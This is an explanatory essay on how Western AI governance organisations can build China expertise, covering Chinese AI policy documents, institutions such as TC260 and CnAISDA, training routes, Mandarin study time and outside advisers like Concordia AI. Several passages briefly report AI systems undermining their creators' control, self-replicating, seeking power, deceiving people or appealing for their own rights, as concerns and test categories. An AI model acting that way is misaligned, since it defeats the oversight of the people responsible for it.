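# How Western AI governance organisations can build expertise on China

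## What China expertise is and why AI governance organisations want it

China expertise is the ability to find, read and weigh Chinese sources, to know who decides what in China, and to judge what a statement or event there means. AI governance organisations (think tanks, research institutes, safety non-profits and funders that work on the regulation and control of AI) need it because they often make claims about Chinese developers and officials. Few staff at Western organisations of this kind read Chinese or have lived in China. An organisation can train its own specialists, rely on outside advisers, or use other people's translations and briefings. The best option depends partly on what the expertise consists of.

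On 14 September 2026, a Chinese committee released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a long catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. China expertise helps an organisation answer questions such as whether the framework binds anyone.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) carries the name of National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes technical standards. TC260 worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, according to the state news agency's notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In China a law's rank generally follows that of the body that enacts it, as McLellan, Leung and Qu point out in *Regulating AI in China* (2024), and a standards committee does not rank high. A reader of the English-language press might well think the framework has more authority than this,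 because the editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the "Chinese government issued" it.

The framework is guidance and has no mandatory force, but regulators can use it to measure companies, according to Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the AI law institute of the China University of Political Science and Law. Wen said this in an interview reposted by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The framework can also influence companies through technical standards. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, explains that the CAC set up compulsory registration and pre-release testing of AI models, with technical standards for how to test. The risk list in version 2.0 of the framework has become the plan for batches of new standards.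 If the same happens with version 3.0, a company that ignores it breaks no law this year but could fail a test later.

The status of many Chinese AI policy documents is hard to tell from their titles. An online index, zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, lists 40 documents from 2017 to 2026, including cabinet opinions, ministry measures, action plans and drafts for comment. Two entries are titled "Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China". Both are scholars' proposals, but someone who cannot tell the document types apart may report them as government bills. By contrast, the 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content, which the CAC and three other agencies issued jointly, are binding. The law firm MoFo distinguishes binding regulation from TC260's practice guides, which only advise on implementation.

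### The four parts

Working out an answer like this takes some mix of Chinese language skills, knowledge of Chinese institutions, technical knowledge of AI, and personal contacts. People often have only one of the four.

TC260 published Framework 3.0 in both Chinese and English, but the English version obscures an ambiguity in the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security. TC260 translated it as "safety" in the framework's title and as part of "cybersecurity" in its own name. A Western reader who sees "AI safety" is likely to think of models that escape human control. For most of the past five years, the CAC's main concern was what it calls "content security", the political risk in what models produce. By Sheehan's account, it has turned to other dangers, such as AI-enabled cyber attacks and psychological harm, only in the last two years or so. Fluency in Chinese is not enough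 to interpret the framework either, because a native speaker with no background in Chinese regulation could read all of it and still not know whether it matters that TC260 wrote it.

That takes knowledge of institutions, and a fair amount of it is available in English. Sheehan's earlier paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), traces the rule-making process. The newer map shows that the CAC writes and enforces most of the binding rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), an economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy among the ministries. The science ministry advises the leadership on the technology's direction, and the industry ministry handles applications and industrial standards. All of them answer to Communist Party commissions, which Sheehan says hold the real power. A reader who knows no Chinese can learn this from the charts in an afternoon,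 but the charts go out of date. For example, a 2023 reorganisation made the science ministry the office of a party commission, and the ministry has since had less to do with domestic AI rules.

Technical knowledge helps a reader recognise what a passage is about. In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. A sinologist could translate the sentence correctly without noticing that Western AI safety researchers have argued about the same scenario for years. Chinese and Western employers seem to weigh technical training differently. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a career review by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, recommends Mandarin and a background in international relations, China studies or security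 studies for China analysts at American and British think tanks. It reports that Chinese think tanks and university departments typically prefer degrees in computer science, AI or electronic engineering to humanities degrees.

Personal contacts provide information that nobody publishes. For example, Beijing never announced the NDRC's coordinating role. Sheehan inferred it partly from what people told him, some of which remains unconfirmed. Contacts can also come from a job that has little to do with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent regularly deals with Vice Premier He Lifeng because both handle economic relations. But contacts can also mislead, because the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold no real power, and powerful people often lack the experience or inclination to talk, as Sheehan observes. An organisation that learns about China from whoever comes to international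 conferences will tend to hear from people who do not make the decisions.

### Tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity

Only some of this fits into a memo. The rest is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for know-how that its holder cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. In Sheehan's chart of the Chinese bureaucracy, some dashed lines stand for control that exists only on paper and others for control that is "real (but not on-paper)". Anyone can copy these lines, but knowing where to draw the next one takes judgement about, say, which informant to believe or how much to read into the NDRC's appearance as second signatory on key regulations from mid-2023. Even Sheehan admits to not knowing what the NDRC's links to three senior leaders mean when taken together.

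Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge from outside. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who popularised the term, argued that it depends largely on what staff already know. Suppose an adviser tells a safety non-profit that the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, is China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. Staff who know how those institutes work will ask what the association's mandate is and whether it does any testing itself. They will find that officials assembled it from existing organisations and that, as Sheehan reports, it may have no power beyond what its members already had. Staff without that background will assume it is another institute of the same kind.

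If much of China expertise is tacit, translations and briefings can convey only part of it. An organisation with little ability to understand and use outside knowledge will get little from even a good adviser, which is a reason to have at least one person on staff who knows the field.

### From the 2018 guide to the headcount

An early call for people with China expertise came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the most effective ways of doing good. In February 2018 its careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, published *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a guide that the philanthropy site Giving Compass attributes to Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse. The Chinese government had announced a plan to lead the world in AI the summer before. The guide listed "China specialist" as a priority career and suggested that the movement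 needed at least ten people with good knowledge of the area within a few years, perhaps four of them working on AI. Good knowledge meant three or more years of relevant study, living in China, or both.

According to the guide, organisations struggled to find people who knew both China and effective altruism, and people with connections to Chinese experts. 80,000 Hours argued that the movement's organisations would find it hard to use someone who knew a lot about China but could not communicate in the movement's terms. This is a problem of absorptive capacity, and the guide's solution was to put the burden on the specialist. Few established China scholars can communicate in those terms, and those who can may be less inclined to challenge what their employers already believe.

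The guide also stated that no Chinese organisation worked explicitly on long-term AI safety, which is no longer true. In the later career review, 80,000 Hours points to the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a Peking University alignment lab, which publish safety research on advanced systems. At a 2025 dialogue in Shanghai, leading Chinese scientists agreed that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Specialists, who in 2018 could report that there was little to follow, now also have to work out which groups matter.

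In the same review, 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time in AI governance and that under 10 per cent of them, or fewer than 100 people, are trying to improve coordination between China and the West. The estimate rests on a small count from October 2021, when the organisation found that three of the 60 staff, affiliates and research fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI worked on China-related topics. That is 5 per cent, and two more people would have raised it to 8 per cent. The count left out the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which the review elsewhere lists among the think tanks with China work. People who work on China-related topics may also lack China expertise, so the figure could be too high or too low.

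80,000 Hours has since updated much of the review to 2026 but kept the old headcount, and nobody seems to have published a newer one for China–West work. AI safety and governance organisations have grown a good deal since 2021. The number of China specialists in them has probably risen too, though their share may not have.

### Why demand rose in 2026

The two governments then gave these organisations a new reason to want specialists. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start official talks on AI. These would be the first under Trump, following one dialogue under the Biden administration in 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two sides established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's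 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

The two governments described the agreement in different words. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and, Berkowitz reported, said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology. China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, includes both texts. The state news agency Xinhua also used "artificial intelligence" in its bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while the State Council expected it "in" November. Anyone who reads English can spot these differences,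 but judging whether they reflect a quiet refusal, a drafting habit or nothing at all requires knowing how Chinese officials write such texts.

Bessent told a New York audience in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the countries exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Lawder and Chiacu reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

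A Western group with a proposal on testing would need to know whom to approach. Sheehan recommends the CAC, but warns that it focuses mostly on domestic matters and seems to have little experience discussing technical issues with foreign officials. The group would also want to know why Beijing might agree. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, suggests that Chinese officials might be motivated by fear that American firms will build powerful cyber tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese networks exposed.

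The small gap between Chinese and American models adds to the demand for China expertise. Western organisations could treat Chinese AI rules as a side issue when Chinese developers were far behind, but they can hardly do so now. Berkowitz read the September agreement as acknowledging that China is a serious competitor. Official talks do not by themselves create posts for specialists, and Sheehan expects each country's domestic actions to matter more, for now, than anything the two agree together. If that is right, organisations need people who can follow Chinese domestic regulation whether or not the dialogue lasts.

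AI governance organisations disagree about how to get China expertise. 80,000 Hours favours training specialists, and some now come through fellowships, though far fewer Americans study in China than before the pandemic. Outside advisers, such as the Beijing-based Concordia AI, appeal most to groups too small to employ a China specialist. The case for shared translations and briefings owes much to Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter. According to 80,000 Hours, he has pointed out that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western coverage of AI, while English readers do not quickly get translations of Chinese coverage.

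## The case for training specialists on staff

A specialist on staff can catch a mistake before anyone outside the organisation sees it. Suppose a colleague planning a paper takes the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a sign that Beijing now puts safety ahead of development. In the Chinese name, development comes first. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) suggest in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the founders may have chosen each order to suit its audience. An outside adviser could point this out too, but advisers often see a paper only when the argument is finished and the deadline is near. A specialist on staff can mention it while the paper is still an outline.

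Colleagues also have to realise they have a question about China before they can ask an adviser. A researcher who assumes that CnAISDA tests models will not think to check whether it does, but a specialist who reads the draft or sits in the meeting will raise the point unprompted.

Over time, the specialist's corrections should make the whole organisation better at understanding and using information about China. Colleagues who have been corrected many times start to ask which Chinese body issued a document and whether it is binding. This won't happen if the specialist works alone on China papers that nobody else in the organisation reads.

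A China specialist need not work only on China. This matters for small organisations, because a non-profit with six employees would otherwise be committing a sixth of its staff to one country. Oliver Guest, who co-wrote two of the works discussed below, works more broadly on the international governance of advanced AI at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

### What specialists have produced

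By October 2024, the United States and Britain had each had an AI safety institute for about a year, but China had not named one. Foreign officials who wanted to discuss safety with a Chinese counterpart had to work out for themselves whom to approach. In the IAPS report *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) looked for government-linked Chinese bodies that did similar work to the American and British institutes.

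They searched Google and Sogou, a Chinese search engine, for two possible translations of "AI safety institute". They also searched for the Chinese for "AI safety" together with five words for testing or assessment, the word for standards, and terms for international cooperation. They then searched Chinese government websites for the same terms and checked English-language work by Concordia AI, Matt Sheehan and the legal scholar Angela Zhang. A body qualified if it had close ties to the government and performed at least one core function of the American and British institutes: technical research (including safety testing), standards and cooperation.

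The result was a table of five recommended counterparts, each matched to a topic:

| Institution | What it is | Recommended topics |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank inside the industry ministry | Safety testing |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institution | Technical research, testing, international cooperation |
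| TC260 | Standards committee | Standards |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | International cooperation |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research institution | International cooperation |

Much of the work went into deciding which organisations to leave out of the table. For example, Peng Cheng Lab's director speaks openly about severe AI risks, but Elmgren and Guest thought the lab's military links made it less suitable. They also doubted the importance of a "Chinese AI Safety Network" announced by the scientist Zeng Yi, partly because its website existed only in English.

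In November 2024, Elmgren and Guest predicted in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that a Chinese institute would probably draw on existing bodies, perhaps as a consortium. Three months later China launched CnAISDA, a network of existing institutions. In an August 2025 note on the report's web summary, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, IAPS observed that most of these institutions already appeared in the report. The prediction was loose, since it also allowed for a new body that merely recruited from existing ones. The report also did not list one member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industrial research body under the industry ministry.

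A June 2025 Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents to explain how the association came about. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a well-connected group in China wanted a counterpart. In June 2024 several Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference spoke in favour of one, and in July the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

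That September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Five months later, CnAISDA launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit under a Chinese name that translates literally to the name on the slide. Anyone who knew both names could have made the connection that day.

Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China abroad. It seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. Several of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association itself does not. Singer and colleagues thought the government backed it chiefly to take part in international discussions, although some of its leading figures seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. The researchers also found that CnAISDA's website was only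 in English. Elmgren and Guest had counted an English-only website against Zeng's network eight months earlier, and anyone who had then dismissed every organisation with such a website would have dismissed the official body as well.

The Carnegie paper suggests, as a guess, that the NDRC, the economic planning agency, might be the association's sponsor within the government. In the 2026 guide to whom the United States should talk to in China, Sheehan says that he and others have heard that CnAISDA does come under the NDRC. He also gives a more mundane account of its origin. While the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, foreign contacts told China that it needed its own institute to be considered for an invitation. This account is compatible with the story of scientists who had campaigned for years, but it gives less reason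 to treat the association as a sign of official concern about AI risk.

In his guide, Sheehan answers a practical question raised by the May 2026 summit by matching Chinese agencies to topics, such as the foreign ministry to multilateral governance. He would have the NDRC lead the Chinese delegation. If the foreign ministry led instead, he would expect its arms control department to take charge, which he would consider an improvement on 2024, when its North America department did. He describes some of the guide as informed speculation because it rests partly on what people in China have told him. He also says he has never arranged government talks, and asks readers for corrections.

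Specialists do not always agree. Elmgren and Guest called the CAC, China's internet regulator, an undesirable counterpart because of its central role in censorship, while Sheehan considers it the best counterpart on mandatory testing. They disagree partly because they were answering different questions, since a technical institute can choose its partners more freely than a government that needs to reach the regulator. The CAC had also broadened its interest in AI risks between the two recommendations. A specialist can judge how much each of these reasons matters, which is not clear from the recommendations alone.

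Work of this kind also goes out of date. Elmgren and Guest recommended BAAI for international cooperation in October 2024. By June 2025, Singer and colleagues had reported that the US government had put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named. An American group that relied on the earlier recommendation could have run into legal trouble. Since 2024, TC260 has also added a working group on AI safety and security, which Sheehan expects to become important.

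Although all three works are public and free, an organisation still has reasons to pay for its own specialist. One is timing. The Carnegie study, which describes itself as the first comprehensive analysis of CnAISDA, came out four months after the association's launch. A group that had to decide in March 2025 whether to write to the association could not wait for it. Another reason is that published work may not answer the organisation's own questions. A funder considering a particular grant to a Chinese university won't find out from the table or the guide whether it is a good idea.

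These are also some of the best examples, and they come from a small circle of people. Elmgren and Guest wrote or co-wrote two of the three. They used Sheehan's earlier articles in their search, Sheehan commented on a draft of the Carnegie study, and his guide refers readers to that study for details. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. A newly trained specialist at a small non-profit, without Carnegie's reputation, would probably find it harder to get dozens of interviews.

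### Training routes

The quickest way to build some expertise is to run a course for people who will never be specialists. In 2023 the China & Global Priorities Group, an online community, ran a six-week discussion group on AI and China. Its readings became the basis of the public *China x AI Reference List* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues). The list warns readers without Chinese or experience of living in China against forming very strong views from a few sources. Six weeks of reading will not prepare someone to do what Elmgren and Guest did, but it could teach a specialist's colleagues enough to ask better questions, and it would require little money.

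The Oxford China Policy Lab runs a three-month, part-time fellowship on US–China relations and emerging technologies. Fellows get mentoring, a network of experts and a chance to publish, according to the listing *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab*. Only Oxford graduate students and affiliated researchers can apply, so most employers could not send their staff. Scott Singer, the Carnegie study's lead author, co-founded the lab, according to Lawfare's contributor page *Scott Singer*.

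The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers three-month, full-time research fellowships. Fellows spend about two weeks exploring the field, then work with a supervisor on their own project, which may lead to a report, a journal article or an op-ed. The London fellowship paid £12,000 in 2026, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, up from £9,000 in 2024, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2024*. The next London round runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*.

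A version in Washington paid $21,000 in 2026 and required the right to work in the United States. It may suit employers better, because people who already worked at a Washington think tank or government office could ask to do it part-time, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. GovAI lists China studies among the relevant kinds of expertise, but the programme consists of research and seminars on AI governance and does not teach Chinese.

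IAPS has its own fellowship, which begins with two weeks in Washington and includes training on AI systems, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Ethan Chiu, who is listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, is adding AI policy to his existing work on China. He is a master's student at Yale and manages China and Taiwan research at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

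Master's programmes in Beijing offer a long stay in China, which none of these fellowships can. The best known are the Yenching Academy at Peking University and Schwarzman Scholars at Tsinghua. Tsinghua is particularly attractive for someone interested in AI governance because CnAISDA gives a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and Xue Lan, who helped build it, is dean of the Schwarzman programme. However, about 80 per cent of Schwarzman students come from outside China, according to Singer and colleagues. Both programmes also teach largely in English. A graduate may therefore know the campus and some of the people at the centre of Chinese AI policy but still be unable to read a draft standard in Chinese.

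The longest route is a doctorate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, offers US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships that cover tuition and fees for five years. At universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, fellows also receive $40,000 a year, and there is a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing. That comes to $210,000 per person over five years, before tuition. The institute lists five fellows, three in the class of 2025 and two in 2026. It took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered its fellowships, and it has not said when it will decide.

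A doctorate gives someone time to learn a subject thoroughly, but a student who starts in 2026 will finish in about 2031. An organisation that needs advice on the present US–China dialogue cannot wait that long. 80,000 Hours put the field at fewer than 100 people, so adding even five fellows sooner would make a difference.

In practice people combine these routes. Kayla Blomquist, one of the five, studied Mandarin as an undergraduate, studied at Peking University and worked as a diplomat in the US Mission to China. She then became a GovAI fellow, co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab and began a doctorate, according to her profile at the Oxford Internet Institute. She had studied Mandarin and spent time in China before the fellowship, so an employer would be wrong to credit her expertise to a three-month programme.

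### How long Mandarin takes

The Foreign Service Institute, where the US State Department trains its diplomats, ranks Mandarin among the "super-hard" languages for English speakers. It allows 88 weeks, or 2,200 class hours, to reach "professional working proficiency" (a score of 3 in both speaking and reading on the US government's scale), compared with 30 weeks for French. These figures reflect about 70 years of teaching, although the time varies with a student's aptitude and experience of other languages.

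Students attend class for 25 hours a week, according to *Teaching the Foreign Service to Speak Foreign Languages* (2016) from ADST, an association that records the history of American diplomacy. Over 88 weeks, that comes to the 2,200 hours. Cornelius Kubler, a scholar of Chinese language teaching, explains that learners of Chinese spend the first year near Washington and the second at a school in Taiwan. The American military's Mandarin course takes almost the same number of hours in fewer weeks, though the two courses may not aim at the same level. The military course averages 64 weeks or 2,240 hours, according to Goodfellow Air Force Base, which is 35 hours a week.

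An employee with a full-time job might manage five hours of lessons a week:

2,200 hours ÷ 5 hours a week = 440 weeks, or about eight and a half years

This assumes no holidays. With six weeks off each year, it takes more than nine and a half years. Ten hours a week without a break would take a little over four years, but few employers would give up a quarter of someone's working week for that long. All these estimates are probably too low, because the 2,200 hours do not include homework and people who study a few hours a week forget more between lessons than full-time students do.

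Spreading out the lessons is still expensive. If the employer counts all 2,200 hours as working time, it pays for 55 weeks of 40 hours, more than a year's salary, plus the teacher's fees. Full-time study costs 88 weeks' salary if the employer keeps paying, but the employee comes back in under two years.

The *Chinese Language Fellowship Program (2026-2027)* offers outside funding to Americans, including permanent residents, who want to improve their Chinese for policy work or scholarship. It does not pay for research, and GovAI's fellowships do not teach Chinese, so someone who needs both language training and research funding has to find two sources of money and, usually, take two periods away from a job.

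The institute's target is also meant for diplomats, who have to hold conversations as well as read. Someone who only reads regulations might need fewer hours, though people disagree about how much fluency the work requires. But even half the institute's total would take more than four years at five hours a week.

### Which half to teach

For an organisation that wants someone who knows both China and AI, the time it takes to learn Chinese is a reason to hire a China specialist and teach that person AI. Someone who already reads Chinese can take a course in AI governance in weeks or months, while an AI researcher who starts Mandarin from scratch will need years to become useful as a reader of Chinese sources.

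Each kind of recruit will make its own mistakes in the meantime. For example, CAICT's testing platform checks whether a model's answers contain "appeals for rights". A China scholar might take this for censorship of citizens who demand their rights. Elmgren and Guest thought that this test and another for "anti-human inclinations" might together reflect concern about humans losing control of AI, with the model appealing for its own rights. Someone who knows the AI safety literature is more likely to think of that reading.

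An AI researcher would be prone to the opposite error. BAAI's platform has a category called "safety and values", which sounds like the work of a Western safety institute. It tests whether a model will help with cyberattacks, but also whether it harms the national image or slanders the Communist Party. The researcher might also see *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) translated as "artificial general intelligence" and conclude that a ministry is planning for superhuman systems. The phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, which covers ordinary chatbots.

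A few months' training could probably teach the China scholar to avoid the first kind of mistake, because much of the AI safety literature is in English and online. The AI researcher can learn these two examples in five minutes, but will struggle to spot the next one without being able to read Chinese. A China scholar also has former teachers and classmates who can answer questions.

There are exceptions. An AI researcher who grew up speaking Mandarin, or studied it at university, needs few or none of the 2,200 hours of language study and mainly has to learn how Chinese institutions work. A job assessing Chinese safety tests in detail may need an engineer more than a sinologist, and a three-month fellowship will not turn a sinologist into an engineer. Time in China can also complicate a security clearance, which matters for jobs that may lead into government.

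### Keeping what the specialist knows

An organisation with one China specialist can lose most of its China expertise if that person resigns. How much remains depends partly on how the specialist worked. Elmgren and Guest published their Chinese search terms and archived many of the web pages they cited, so a successor who reads Chinese could repeat the search. Knowledge from interviews is harder to pass on. Sheehan's statement that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC rests on what people told him, and a successor could not easily ask the same people whether it is still true.

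The usual remedy for losing a specialist is to have a second person who takes part in the interviews, meets the contacts and co-writes the papers. Where money is short, this could be a junior researcher who reads Chinese. While the specialist is still on staff, a second reader of Chinese can also check their sources, which nobody else there can do. Singer and colleagues thank six people, including Sheehan, for comments on their drafts. A lone specialist at a small non-profit has to find such readers elsewhere. If the non-profit cannot afford a second person, it can hope to keep only the specialist's notes and introductions when the specialist leaves.

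Isolation also harms a specialist's work, though more slowly. A China scholar in a university department hears colleagues argue about party politics, local government and the economy. At an AI organisation, the same person talks mostly to people who know less about China, and may go for months without meeting anyone who can correct a mistaken interpretation. Outside groups can make up for some of this. The University of Oxford has hosted a discussion group, whose speakers included Blomquist, that people from outside the university could join, in some cases remotely. The Penn Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations runs fellowships that bring together younger experts on China to contribute to policy debates across the Asia-Pacific. Employers can help by counting time spent in such groups as work. General China seminars are more useful for this purpose than groups devoted to China and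 AI, whose members tend to read the same few authors.

A trained specialist also needs a job to move into after a fellowship. Most of the fellowships are for people at or near the start of their careers, and a small organisation may have no post above researcher to offer them afterwards. GovAI accepts experienced professionals and sometimes adapts its terms for them, but it offers a three-month fellowship rather than a long-term job. Someone who has spent two years on Mandarin and five on a doctorate has good reason to look for work in universities, government or companies instead.

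Such moves are not always a loss to AI governance as a whole. GovAI's former fellows have gone to think tanks such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND, as well as to governments and AI companies, where they can still use what they learned. Some senior posts do exist, such as Singer's current role co-directing Carnegie's work on the United States, China and AI. But the organisation that paid for the training loses the specialist to another employer. A small group can reduce that risk by letting its China specialist move up into broader work on international AI policy, if someone else has learned enough by then to take over the Chinese sources.

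## The case for relying on outside advisers

Many organisations have too few questions about China to keep a specialist busy. Suppose a non-profit needs ten days of expert help a year, to check two papers and prepare for a conference. Training an employee in Mandarin through the Foreign Service Institute's course would take 440 working days, as many as the non-profit would need from an adviser over 44 years. The non-profit could instead hire someone who already reads Chinese and have them spend the rest of the year on other subjects, but they would then follow China less closely than an adviser who works mostly on China.

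Good specialists are also scarce. If 80,000 Hours is right that fewer than 100 people work full-time on coordination between China and the West, they cannot join the staff of every think tank and funder that has a question. But a few of them, working as outside advisers, could answer questions from dozens of these organisations.

An adviser who lives in China has contacts that an employee in London or Washington can hardly match. In July 2026 Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, 2026). The same month Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, held a forum in Shanghai. The speakers included Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue Lan, who helped to build CnAISDA, according to Concordia's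 newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. A foreign think tank might have had a better reception than the delegation, which arrived while Washington was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models. But a visitor's access depends far more on relations between the two governments than a local organisation's does.

### What passes through each arrangement

The loosest arrangement is an affiliate post, which gives an outsider a title and some regular contact with the staff. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI, lists Concordia's founder and chief executive as a policy affiliate at GovAI. An affiliate who hears about a project early can say that its premise is wrong, but the staff aren't obliged to ask for advice, nor the affiliate to give it. Affiliate posts also make the headcounts harder to interpret. Tse has held posts at both organisations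 in the 2021 80,000 Hours count, so some of the expertise in that small total may have belonged to an outside adviser.

A client who pays for consulting gets an answer to its own question, usually in private. Tse recalled in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, that around 2019 he advised OpenAI on the social effects of early language models such as GPT-2 and on how to release them. Outsiders cannot check private advice like this. A commissioned report can be published, so other specialists can find its mistakes, but it takes months and has to leave out whatever the adviser's contacts said in confidence.

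Reviewing a draft may take an adviser only a few hours. The review often comes too late to change the argument, but sending the adviser a one-page outline at the start would largely solve this problem.

An adviser who introduces a client to a contact also vouches for the client. A professor in Beijing who ignores an email from an unknown non-profit may answer a former colleague. The adviser can also explain that a polite reply about a busy autumn means no. If the client wastes the professor's time, however, the adviser's reputation suffers, so a careful adviser will sometimes refuse to make an introduction.

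Advisers and clients can also work together on track two dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from two countries, held alongside or in place of government talks. American AI companies, including OpenAI, met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023 to discuss safety, and the meetings became public only the next year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists draft joint statements. They agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024: AI should not replicate itself autonomously, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. They met in Venice that September and called for coordinated oversight across countries, safety frameworks for the most advanced AI, and global research funding, according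 to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025).

Anyone can read these statements, but participants in the dialogue also learn which wording a Chinese scientist refused to sign, and why. Another dialogue, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and a security centre at Tsinghua University, produced parallel glossaries of AI terms. Compiling such glossaries can expose ambiguities like that of *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

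Former American officials make a similar argument for official talks, saying they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Unofficial talks can provide less of this insight because professors cannot speak for ministries. Sheehan's warning that the easiest people to talk to often hold no real power applies here too.

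### Concordia AI

Tse began in AI at Tsinghua, then worked on governance in Britain and the United States before returning to Beijing. There he helped the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence write a set of ethics principles and founded Concordia around the same time. Giving Compass credits him as a co-author of the 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours.

On the podcast he described three lines of work at Concordia. It sits on national standards committees and gives expert advice to government bodies. It helps Chinese AI companies and laboratories write and apply safety frameworks. It also brings Chinese and foreign experts together and explains Chinese developments to foreigners. A Western client's adviser is therefore also working with Chinese regulators and developers. These ties are a large part of the adviser's value, and they are also the basis of most objections to relying on Concordia.

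Two of Concordia's staff show how closely it is tied to Western institutions. Kwan Yee Ng was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took a master's degree at Peking University as a Yenching Scholar, and then worked there with the international relations professor Wang Jisi, according to Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng*. She is now a research affiliate at an Oxford institute and manages Concordia's work on the United Nations, AI summits and track two dialogues, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Jason Zhou was a Schwarzman Scholar at Tsinghua and worked for the US-China Business Council in Beijing, according to *Jason Zhou*, his contributor page at Stanford's DigiChina project. Both took Beijing master's programmes that also train specialists for Western think tanks.

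Ng is also in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence on AI risks by Bengio (2026) and an international team. Countries including China nominate experts to comment on its drafts. Tse belonged to the consultative network of the UN's advisory body on AI, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (Carnegie Council, 2024), a podcast in which he and Ng presented their research.

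That research appears in Concordia AI's series of reports, *State of AI Safety in China*. Concordia published the first in October 2023 and the latest, with an interactive website, on 14 July 2026. They cover Chinese law, diplomacy, research, expert opinion and company practice. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI and identified 11 key research groups. By the end of 2024, Concordia counted 24. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was the main author of three or more papers.

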